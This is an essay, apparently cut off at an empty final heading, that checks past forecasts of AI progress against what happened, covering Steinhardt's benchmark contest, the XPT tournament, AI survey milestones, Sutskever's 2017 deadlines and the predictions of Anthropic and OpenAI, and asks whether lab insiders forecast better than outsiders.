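Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, reprinted by SHRM, he recalls challenging them in mid-2022 to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without training it specifically for the questions. American pupils take the exam for university credit, and he chose it because it requires critical thinking as well as recall. He expected the work to take two or three years, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*, but OpenAI did it in a few months. The model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote outstanding answers to six open-ended ones.

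Gates's essay, as quoted by Zee News, dates the demonstration to September. A later podcast, as reported by Business Insider, puts it in August, about two months after the challenge. On either date OpenAI had only just finished training GPT-4, so the training run must have been well under way when Gates set the test. OpenAI did no specific training for the exams it reported, and found that the model's ability to pass them came mainly from its original training on text. The few months between the challenge and the demonstration therefore reflect how close GPT-4 was to completion in mid-2022, rather than how long it takes to teach a model biology.

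If Gates had known how far along the training run was and what OpenAI expected from it, he would probably have guessed months instead of years. This is one of the clearest cases of missing information, though it rests on his memory of a guess he apparently didn't write down. Secrecy may not fully explain why his guess was wrong. GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 on the exam, but OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 4, and 3 is normally a pass. The version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI tested may have been newer than Gates's challenge, but passing the exam was a smaller advance than he thought.

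### Steinhardt's contest and Minerva

Steinhardt's group recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters had to give a full probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH; MATH consists of competition problems that require a worked-out answer instead of a choice from a list. The other two tested recognition of deliberately altered images and of actions in short videos. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for the later years.

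The forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the upper tails of the forecasts. Progress on video was also somewhat faster than they expected, but progress on altered images was slower. The MATH forecast had seemed bold because the record was then 6.9%. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected the MATH score to pass 50% by 2025.

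The forecast for MATH was too low because of Minerva, a model Google had trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and the result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had waited one more day, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, which is a good reason not to read much into the size of a single year's error. But the forecast for 2025 was only slightly above 50%, and Minerva reached that level three years early, so a one-day delay would not have made that forecast accurate.

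Access to a lab's secrets probably would not have prevented this error. Forecasters entered the contest by the end of September 2021, nine months before Minerva appeared, and there is no sign that anyone had a score like Minerva's then. A Google employee might have known of plans for larger models, but this would have helped surprisingly little. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) notes that the largest version of Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored only 7 points higher than the one with 62 billion. The smaller model, about one-ninth the size, therefore still scored about 43%.

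Most of the gain came from the mathematical training text and from better ways of using a model, such as having it write out its steps and taking the most common answer from many attempts. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and predicted that substantial progress would need better algorithms. That prediction was right, but the better algorithms arrived sooner than almost anyone expected.

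A careful outsider could hardly have predicted 50% on MATH for June 2022, but could have given it a higher probability. One commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought that even 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight. Such jumps are fairly common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

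The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without the limit there was about a 40% chance his 90% range would have included the MMLU result, but he did not think it would have included the MATH result. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast made with software that had no such limit. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

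### What GPT-4 would have told the XPT

Forecasters in the XPT predicted the best benchmark scores as of the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute later calculated the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. The first three rows are best read as the chance of scoring at least that well, since a probability for one exact score wouldn't be meaningful. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of understanding long passages. The last row covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths competition for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

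| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median year for the gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

Unreleased results mattered most on the MMLU question, where knowing GPT-4's score would have removed most of the surprise. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, when the best published score was 75.2%. A record can't go down, so a forecaster who knew GPT-4's score could have ruled out every lower result. The probability superforecasters gave to any model reaching 86.4% by the end of 2024 isn't public. If it was 20%, ruling out lower scores would have raised their probability for the actual outcome from 7.2% to 36%. If it was 30%, their probability for the actual outcome would have risen to 24%, about what the experts gave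 without knowing the score. A thoughtful forecaster would have raised it further, since two years remained for someone to beat GPT-4.

Knowing about GPT-4 would have helped forecasters less with MATH. GPT-4's published maths results include 92.0% on GSM-8K, where the previous best was 87.3%. But GSM-8K consists of primary-school word problems, and OpenAI had included part of its training set in GPT-4's own training, so the score was a doubtful guide to harder problems. By June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers had trained further to write solutions step by step. Steinhardt attributes roughly 11 points of the gain since Minerva to the underlying model and 8 to the step-by-step training, and subtracts one because the new model was trained on less mathematical text. By that rough guess, a forecaster who knew about GPT-4 in October 2022 could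 have anticipated a little more than half of the following year's progress.

The forecasters also had to predict the next 18 months, during which OpenAI released o1. The earliest known research result for o1 dates from November 2023, so an insider in October 2022 would also have had to guess at most of what happened in that period.

Seeing GPT-4's scores might have made the Olympiad forecasts worse. GPT-4 got 30 points out of 150 on the AMC 10, an early-round American maths contest, six fewer than GPT-3.5. It beat GPT-3.5 on the AMC 12, a contest for older pupils, but its 60 points put it only around the middle of the field. A superforecaster shown these results could easily have moved their forecast for a gold medal past 2035. Nobody had an unreleased model in 2022 that could win gold, and even days before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*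 noted that no system had yet reached that level.

The QuALITY forecasts leave less to explain, because the experts gave the outcome nearly even odds and the superforecasters gave it one in five. GPT-4's published benchmark results don't include a QuALITY score, so it's hard to say what an insider could have added to them.

### Good forecasts without the secret

Some outsiders forecast GPT-4's MMLU score rather well without knowing about GPT-4. On 17 July 2022, after Minerva came out, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the MMLU and MATH records for June 2023. The MMLU record was GPT-4's 86.4%, which fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution, and the MATH record fell at the 41st, so neither was a surprise. Metaculus users, forecasting on the same day, did slightly better than Steinhardt.

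Hypermind's forecasters answered the same questions in a new round that stayed open until 14 August. They had a month's more information but did much worse on MMLU. In July their median forecast for the following summer was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% Steinhardt had already estimated would come from combining the public methods of Minerva and Chinchilla. GPT-4's score was far outside their range.

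A Hypermind forecaster who had seen GPT-4 could have given the right answer, so by the counterfactual test, GPT-4's secrecy accounts for the whole error. But Steinhardt and Metaculus avoided most of the same surprise using only public information. Since either seeing GPT-4 or making better use of public information would have prevented most of the error, dividing the blame between them is even harder than dividing credit between two corrections. It seems fair to fault Hypermind's forecasters for treating 86.4% as nearly impossible, but not for failing to predict that exact score.

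Steinhardt graded his own forecasts, and two questions are a small sample. His reasoning was also worse than his scores suggest. His list of ways that models might improve on MATH left out training on more data as they grew, and he had not allowed for anything getting worse. He got the right total partly because most of the improvements he listed happened, though he had expected only some of them to.

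The XPT superforecasters failed to use public information. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH at the end of 2024 was 55%. Minerva had just scored 50.3%. They in effect considered it very unlikely that the record would rise by another five points in two and a half years, which makes sense only if most of them had not heard of Minerva. The experts forecast as if they had. Some superforecasters may have run out of time, and they later raised their forecasts. At least one XPT participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

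### Applying the calibration test

A calibrated forecaster's probabilities for results at least as high (or as early) as the actual ones should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and average about 50% over many questions. Over the four AI outcomes, the superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts averaged 24.6%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25.

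These questions were related, though, and if all four outcomes rose and fell together, the chances of these results would be about 1 in 10 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4 for the experts. The experts' results could well be bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' results, but four related outcomes aren't enough to rule it out.

Hypermind's record is worse. Of its four results on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and 2023, three fell far into the upper tail of the forecasts, and only MATH in 2023 was inside the range. The surprises came in both years and from more than one company. Secrecy is a poor excuse for repeating the mistake, because Hypermind's forecasters could have read about the first year's misses before the second round closed, and they had just seen a lab publish a result seven times the previous record. However, some of them may not have updated their old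 forecasts, and the software still restricted their ranges.

Steinhardt thinks practice at calibration explains part of the difference between good and bad forecasts. His median forecast for the MATH benchmark at the end of 2024 was 80.7%, almost identical to the XPT experts' 80%, but the experts were too sure of theirs. Their 95th percentile was 95%, while his was 97.5%. In August 2023, Metaculus gave about a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's.

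### Milestones that had already passed

The 2022 AI Impacts survey provides an unusually direct check on the role of secrecy, because AI had already reached some of its milestones before it ran. The organisers kept those milestones to match the questions in a 2016 survey. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander used three judges to decide which of the survey's 32 milestones AI had reached by mid-2023. Nine had arrived earlier than the respondents' median forecast, and none had arrived later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

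Three of those nine had already happened when the survey began. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, though the judges thought it had done so in 2021. They also gave 2025 for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, which AI had managed in 2021. No lab was hiding any of these results. A few respondents answered zero years, but Alexander suggests that others may have assumed a survey about the future would not ask about the past, and concluded that the question must mean something harder.

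ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could do five other tasks that respondents had expected to take AI another four to ten years. They gave similar estimates for other hard tasks, including some that AI could already do. They seem to have chosen timelines that sounded reasonable. Secrecy would be a better explanation if they had been wrong only about tasks that an unreleased model could do. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. In 2022, only months before that date, the median forecast had moved to 2025.

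The 2016 respondents had no access to GPT-4 either, and they did much better. Of the milestones that had come due, they predicted six too early and six too late. Some of that was luck, because similar guesses of a few years turned out to be good in the 2016 survey and terrible in the 2022 one. Alexander also found that respondents gave inconsistent answers when the 2016 survey worded the same question differently. Many of them probably guessed on the spot and had no existing forecast that a leaked model could have corrected.

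Metaculus users reacted more to public papers than to the release of a model that had been kept secret. One of the site's most popular questions asks when an AI will be able to pass a set of tests that includes the SAT, a video game and a long conversation with a judge. The median forecast moved sharply earlier around April 2022, when Google published PaLM, and hardly moved when GPT-4 came out. Daniel Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, also moved his forecast earlier that spring. He said this was mostly because he had thought the question through again, and that little of it came from what he had learned at work.

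GPT-4's announcement may have changed forecasts little because Metaculus users already expected a model like it. But they had not responded consistently to public evidence before then. After GPT-3, their median forecast fell from 2055 to 2033, then gradually rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason.

### Simple rules

Across the 38 XPT questions that had resolved, the typical individual forecaster was less accurate than two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. It slightly beat the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

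The four AI outcomes above make up only about a tenth of the 38 questions, too few to conclude that forecasters should have just extended the lines on AI benchmarks. Many of the other questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where assuming no change is hard to beat. But on MATH in 2021, assuming no change would have meant predicting 6.9% for the following June.

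Forecasters can extrapolate only when past results show a trend. Before Minerva, a line through the MATH results was nearly flat. Afterwards, a line drawn from 7% in mid-2021 to 50% in mid-2022 would have passed 100% before the end of 2023.

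## What people inside the labs predicted

Outside forecasters mostly underestimated AI in 2021 and 2022. People inside the labs made few predictions that anyone can score, but the dates they named were usually too early. The best examples are in Ilya Sutskever's emails to Elon Musk in the summer of 2017, including the one in which he asked for 5,000 GPUs.

### Sutskever's deadlines

Two of the emails that OpenAI published, from 12 June and 12 July 2017, contain eight predictions with clear deadlines.

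| Prediction | Deadline | Date met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software masters one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | August 2017 |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | August 2017 | Not met |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates balls | December 2017 | October 2019 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not met |
| AI proves a long-standing theorem | July 2020 | 2026 |
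| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | September 2025 at the earliest |
| There are convincing chatbots | July 2020 | November 2022 at the latest |
| Hardware gets ten times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | Not met |

Sutskever's most accurate prediction was about OpenAI's Dota software, the project the lab was closest to finishing. By 12 July the software had beaten a player in the North American top 30, but people could still defeat it by playing strangely. It beat the world's best players on 11 August, a month later than he had predicted.

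The robot hand took much longer. In December 2018, a year after the deadline, Sam Altman was still planning the demonstrations for early 2019. The hand solved the cube in October 2019, using a different method from the one Sutskever had named. It solved only about one in five of the hardest scrambles.

Adversarial examples are pictures with changes that people hardly notice but that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's defence was "starting to work" on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and promised a complete solution within seven weeks. Sixteen months after that deadline, Altman was still only hoping for a model that would "never make an image classification mistake a human wouldn't". Researchers still have no complete solution. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were also too optimistic about adversarial examples.

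Robotics is also far from solved, and OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021. The prediction about theorems depends on what counts as AI, because a conventional theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. Sutskever presumably meant neural networks. Around the start of 2026, these began to solve old but obscure problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and later that year they began to solve famous ones.

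In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had come second to a human in another contest, so AI was not winning consistently before then. The prediction about chatbots was the best of the three-year predictions. GPT-3 could hold a fairly convincing conversation in mid-2020, and ChatGPT certainly could in November 2022. Sutskever also expected, correctly, that no program would pass the Turing test by 2020. In that test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

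The hardware forecast was much further off. A tenfold gain each year for four to five years would be a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. In July 2017, the fastest Nvidia chip that labs could readily buy, the P100, did about 21 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The H100, released in 2022, did about 990 trillion, or 47 times as many.

Private information may have made this forecast worse. A chip designer, whose name OpenAI removed from the email, had told Sutskever that he could build a card to rival Google's chips in two years. Sutskever thought the design from Cerebras, the start-up OpenAI considered merging with, was even further ahead. Chip designers looking for customers have reason to promise a lot, and an outsider relying only on the published speeds of past chips might have made a better forecast.

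If ChatGPT counts as the first convincing chatbot, five of Sutskever's eight predictions came true, but each of the five took roughly two to five times as long as he had allowed.

### Ten years, or fifteen

Sutskever also wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use so much compute that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to find that algorithm after another two to four years of experiments, which puts the earliest date between 2023 and 2025. This was not a central estimate, so the fact that AGI did not arrive by then is weaker evidence against his forecast than a missed deadline would be.

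Greg Brockman gave a longer horizon in January 2018, when he told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI could happen within ten years, or by January 2028. He was describing how well their pitch to donors and investors was going, though people often quote the line as a forecast. In the same email he made a prediction that is easier to check, saying he believed OpenAI was on course to solve AI safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In September 2026, more than five years after that deadline, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

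Ordinary employees seem to have been more cautious. They voted every year on when AGI would arrive, according to Karen Hao's 2020 article, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI’s bid to save the world*. Their estimates differed widely, and half the lab bet that it was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Most of them saw the vote as a bit of fun, so the exact number deserves little weight. But nobody was using it to raise money, so it is probably a better guide to what insiders believed than either email.

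### What the labs could calculate

Labs have predicted some results of their own training runs very well. In the best-known case, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. A larger model may suddenly get better at one kind of sentence and worse at another, but the loss is an average, so these changes mostly cancel out. A smooth curve fitted to the small models' losses therefore extends to the large model.

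OpenAI's researchers predicted GPT-4's coding ability by looking for another average that behaved in the same way. On HumanEval, the benchmark of short Python problems, a model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. The researchers took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems and reversed the sign. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the result roughly follows

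−mean[ln(pass rate)] = α · C^−k

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants that the researchers fitted to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

Suppose a small model has an average of 2.3 on the left-hand side, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10%. (These numbers are invented.) If k is 0.174, using a thousand times the compute multiplies the average by 1,000^−0.174, or 0.30. This lowers the average to 0.69 and raises the typical pass rate to 50%. Another tenfold increase in compute would raise the pass rate to 63%.

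The formula works only for problems that small models can already solve occasionally. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is undefined, so there is nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI left out the hardest problems. The formula cannot help forecasters predict when AI will first do something that no current model can do.

Outsiders could have copied the method, since Kaplan and colleagues had published the idea behind it in 2020, but they lacked the data needed to estimate the formula's constants, which depend on a lab's own architecture, training text and settings. They also didn't know what compute figure to put into the formula.

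### What surprised them

Ganguli and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Anthropic, described the limits of such forecasts in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, nine months before ChatGPT came out. They included Jared Kaplan, whose scaling laws had made the loss predictable. One of their examples was adding two three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the answer right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter model. The loss fell smoothly over the same range of sizes.

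A smooth improvement can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the answer. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. To predict the jump, a lab that knew the loss in advance would still have to know how the loss relates to accuracy on each step and how many steps the task has.

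Ganguli and colleagues concluded that developers can be confident a larger model will be better overall without knowing which new abilities it will have. Users may discover an ability after release. Most forecasting questions are about such abilities, so a lab's advantage over outsiders is smaller than the GPT-4 curve suggests.

OpenAI's staff were also surprised by how people responded to ChatGPT, even though they knew the model well and had already sold access to similar ones. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023, *The Atlantic*) reported that employees bet on how many people would be using it after a week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. The employees had all the inside information, but it was of little use because the number of users depended on the public.

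### Anthropic's forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made more checkable forecasts than most heads of labs. In April 2024, he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that models on the market had cost about $100 million to train and that those then in training would cost closer to $1 billion. He expected training costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 probably cost about $400 million and the most expensive known run as of July 2026 about $600 million, so Amodei's range for 2025 and 2026 looks 8 to 17 times too high. The XPT superforecasters' estimates were too low by a similar factor. Amodei did not define his terms and may have meant the full price of the hardware. But if he meant the cost of a single run, and outsiders have not missed a more expensive one, he was badly wrong about what a lab's chief executive should know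 best.

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The blogger jessicata marked the first part false in *2025 in AI predictions*, though commenters disagreed over whether he meant all code, useful code or only Anthropic's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. He was right about the direction, but "most" is a weaker claim than 90%, and it came at least nine months after his original deadline.

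Anthropic also made its best-known forecast that March, in advice to the White House, that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had used the term in an earlier essay for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. A lab could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt found three versions of the forecast. In the original essay, Amodei thought that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In its formal submission to the government, Anthropic wrote that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Only the blog post announcing the submission used the words "we expect", which made the forecast sound much more confident than it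 had in the essay. Anthropic gave no probability, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

He said the forecast would be wrong if AI clearly could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office work by the start of July 2027. To work out what would have to happen first, he took a published scenario called AI 2027 and compressed its later stages into 60% of the time.

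| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes their day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | They work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | They work about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
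| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt's main objection was that this was far faster than the trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. Extending METR's trend to the end of 2026 gave 16 hours, or 3 hours if AI had to succeed 80% of the time. Greenblatt guessed that AI could manage only about half that length on real tasks inside a lab, which are messier than test problems. He therefore expected December 2026 to look like the March row of the table.

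He also doubted that automating engineering would lead to powerful AI within months. He estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on other things, like compute. He expected a long tail of skills that AI would be slow to learn. The counterargument he found most persuasive was that AI could barely do this kind of engineering 18 months earlier, so the trend had a short history.

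The result won't be known until mid-2027. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 50% will get 0.25 whatever happens. Greenblatt's 6% will get 0.004 if powerful AI has not arrived and 0.88 if it has. By June 2026 Amodei had moved to a later date, writing that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But in September he wrote, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Greenblatt had doubted that AI's help would speed up progress so soon.

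### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, described the dates as internal goals and said they might be quite wrong.

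The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first one, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the target, the definition and the measurements, so this is a weaker test than a public benchmark. It did publish a good deal of evidence:

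- By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use, was getting through more than $600 of AI computation a day at list prices.
- AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Before June, the figure had been below one.
- Agents had become more successful at tasks of various lengths since January, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.
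- High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also expected research as a whole to speed up by less than these figures, because compute and other factors limit it.

The announcement puts OpenAI in September 2026 somewhere between the March and June rows of Greenblatt's table. This is behind the pace Anthropic's forecast required, but ahead of what Greenblatt expected even for December. The comparison is loose because Greenblatt was considering a random sample of engineering tasks that AI completes alone, whereas OpenAI's intern works under direction.

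The date for the intern is one of the few insider predictions of a major advance in AI that turned out about right. It was less than a year away when OpenAI set it, and the company was spending heavily to meet it. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research. The date for the second goal, March 2028, is two months after the end of Brockman's ten years.

In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It said its research progress appeared to indicate this. AI made significant discoveries in mathematics well before the end of 2026, so people with access to OpenAI's unpublished results underpredicted progress over the following 12 months.

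### The argument from incentives

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to industry leaders' forecasts. Press reports had just revealed that several labs were having trouble with their next models, and leaders who had promised years of further scaling were suddenly talking about other methods. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor took this as a sign that the earlier promises had never been well founded.

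They considered each reason for trusting insiders. Insiders see unreleased models, but several companies were so close together that this gave them a few months' lead at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Insiders also have technical expertise, but so do academics, and extending a trend line takes little expertise. Business and social conditions matter at least as much, and engineers tend to neglect them. Industry leaders had also been far too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade.

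Narayanan and his colleagues think these advantages are small compared with a large disadvantage, that insiders gain from saying certain things. Sutskever had a reason to promote scaling while he was at OpenAI and the company needed money. He then left to found Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with much less capital, which gave him a reason to say that scaling was no longer enough, and he did say so.

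This fits the 2017 emails, which Sutskever wrote to a donor, and the staff vote, where people with nothing to gain gave later dates. But the essay contains no systematic record of insiders' predictions, and the researchers said somebody should compile one. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata scored, by insiders and outsiders alike, were too optimistic. She pointed out that people who expect little to happen rarely make memorable predictions, which biases the existing record toward optimism.

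OpenAI's o3 soon gave a reason to doubt the essay's claim that a few months' lead hardly matters. OpenAI announced the reasoning model on 20 December 2024, two days after the essay appeared, and it did far better than o1 on hard maths and programming problems. While outsiders were debating whether progress had stalled, people at OpenAI had results showing that it hadn't. Narayanan and his colleagues had, however, said it was too early to declare scaling dead, and they expected reasoning models to improve quickly.

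Incentives also don't explain every insider's forecast. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 since before Google bought the company in 2014, and he repeated it in 2025. His date stayed the same while his company's need for money changed completely. OpenAI's modest forecast about discoveries did nothing to promote its products. In September 2026, on the same weekend that OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki published an essay on the dangers of faster progress and said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Warnings about a product's power could also be advertising, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. But if optimism and alarm both count as salesmanship, we can't use incentives to predict what insiders will say.

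Matthews makes a more general reply in *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 he attended a conference where most conversations were about the risks of advanced AI, and he wrote an article dismissing them. Many of the people he met bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important, before OpenAI existed and when there was little money in the idea. He now thinks they were plainly right. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who projected in 2024 that AI infrastructure investment would reach $520 billion in 2026. Many people found that projection extreme, but Matthews put the likely total at $650 billion to $700 billion, which would make it 20% to 26% too low.

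This is good evidence that people could expect a lot from AI without a financial motive. It is weaker evidence for trusting labs, because only some of the people Matthews praises ever worked at one. He also works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded research on AI risk. He remembers the believers who turned out to be right, though he does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions went badly.

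Insiders also differ in their incentives. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader compared asking AI companies about AI to asking carmakers how fast cars will be in five years. Another replied that carmakers have every reason to exaggerate, and that they would rather hear from the engineers, especially off the record. OpenAI's staff vote is about the closest public evidence to an off-the-record view from engineers.

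### Wrong dates and wrong directions

Several predictions were right about the event but wrong about the date. Sutskever expected AI to win programming contests by 2020, and it did so in 2025. The predictions about his theorem, his chatbots and the Rubik's cube also came true late, as did Amodei's about 90% of code. Even self-driving cars belong on this list, since Narayanan and his colleagues accept that autonomous driving is "finally real". OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was also wrong mainly about the date, but the event came earlier than predicted.

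Other errors were about which problems would be solved first. In 2017 Sutskever thought that the decisive algorithm would come from agents competing in a simulation. He expected robotics to be solved within three years, but hoped only for convincing chatbots. Models that learned from text now write software and prove theorems, while robotics remains unsolved. He also promised a complete solution to adversarial examples in seven weeks, but nine years of larger models and better hardware have not produced one.

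The difference matters to anyone who acts on a forecast. An investor who backed OpenAI in 2019 because they expected more compute to lead to much better AI did extremely well, even if every date in the pitch was five years too early. A forecaster who entered Sutskever's dates in a tournament ending in July 2020 would have finished close to last.

For forecasters in the XPT, insiders' publicly stated belief in scaling was more useful than the dates they predicted. A forecaster who heavily discounted the dates could still have concluded that people who had seen the labs' unpublished results expected large improvements. That was a reason to raise the upper end of a forecast range, even without changing the median.

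## Insiders and outsiders asked the same questions

The insiders' early dates are hard to compare with the outsiders' low benchmark forecasts because the two groups seldom forecast the same things. Sutskever predicted robots and chatbots, while the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest predicted scores on maths tests.

The date of a forecast matters as much as the question. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. One question asked for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems on which the record was 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which scored the survey, found that the median from before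 the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median from after it about 10 points too high. Comparing an OpenAI employee's answer from January with an outsider's from early December would therefore have shown a large difference caused by the announcement, not by where either person worked.

### What else differs between the groups

Even when they answer the same question on the same date, lab employees differ from outsiders in optimism as well as knowledge, because people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to want a job at a lab. Employees may therefore give higher forecasts even on subjects where their lab has no secrets, and they will look well informed whenever AI beats most forecasts. One way to tell optimism from inside knowledge is to compare employees' forecasts across questions. Optimism should raise their forecasts on nearly every question, whereas inside knowledge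 should help most with whatever their own lab is about to release.

Employees who own shares also have a reason to promote AI, but this probably distorts their public statements more than it distorts their answers to a survey that publishes only group medians.

Confidentiality can also keep the best-informed forecasts out of a survey. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's score can skip the question, as one entrant in Steinhardt's contest did with MMLU, or answer as if they hadn't seen it. Either way, the results understate the difference between what lab employees and outsiders know.

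### The monthly panel

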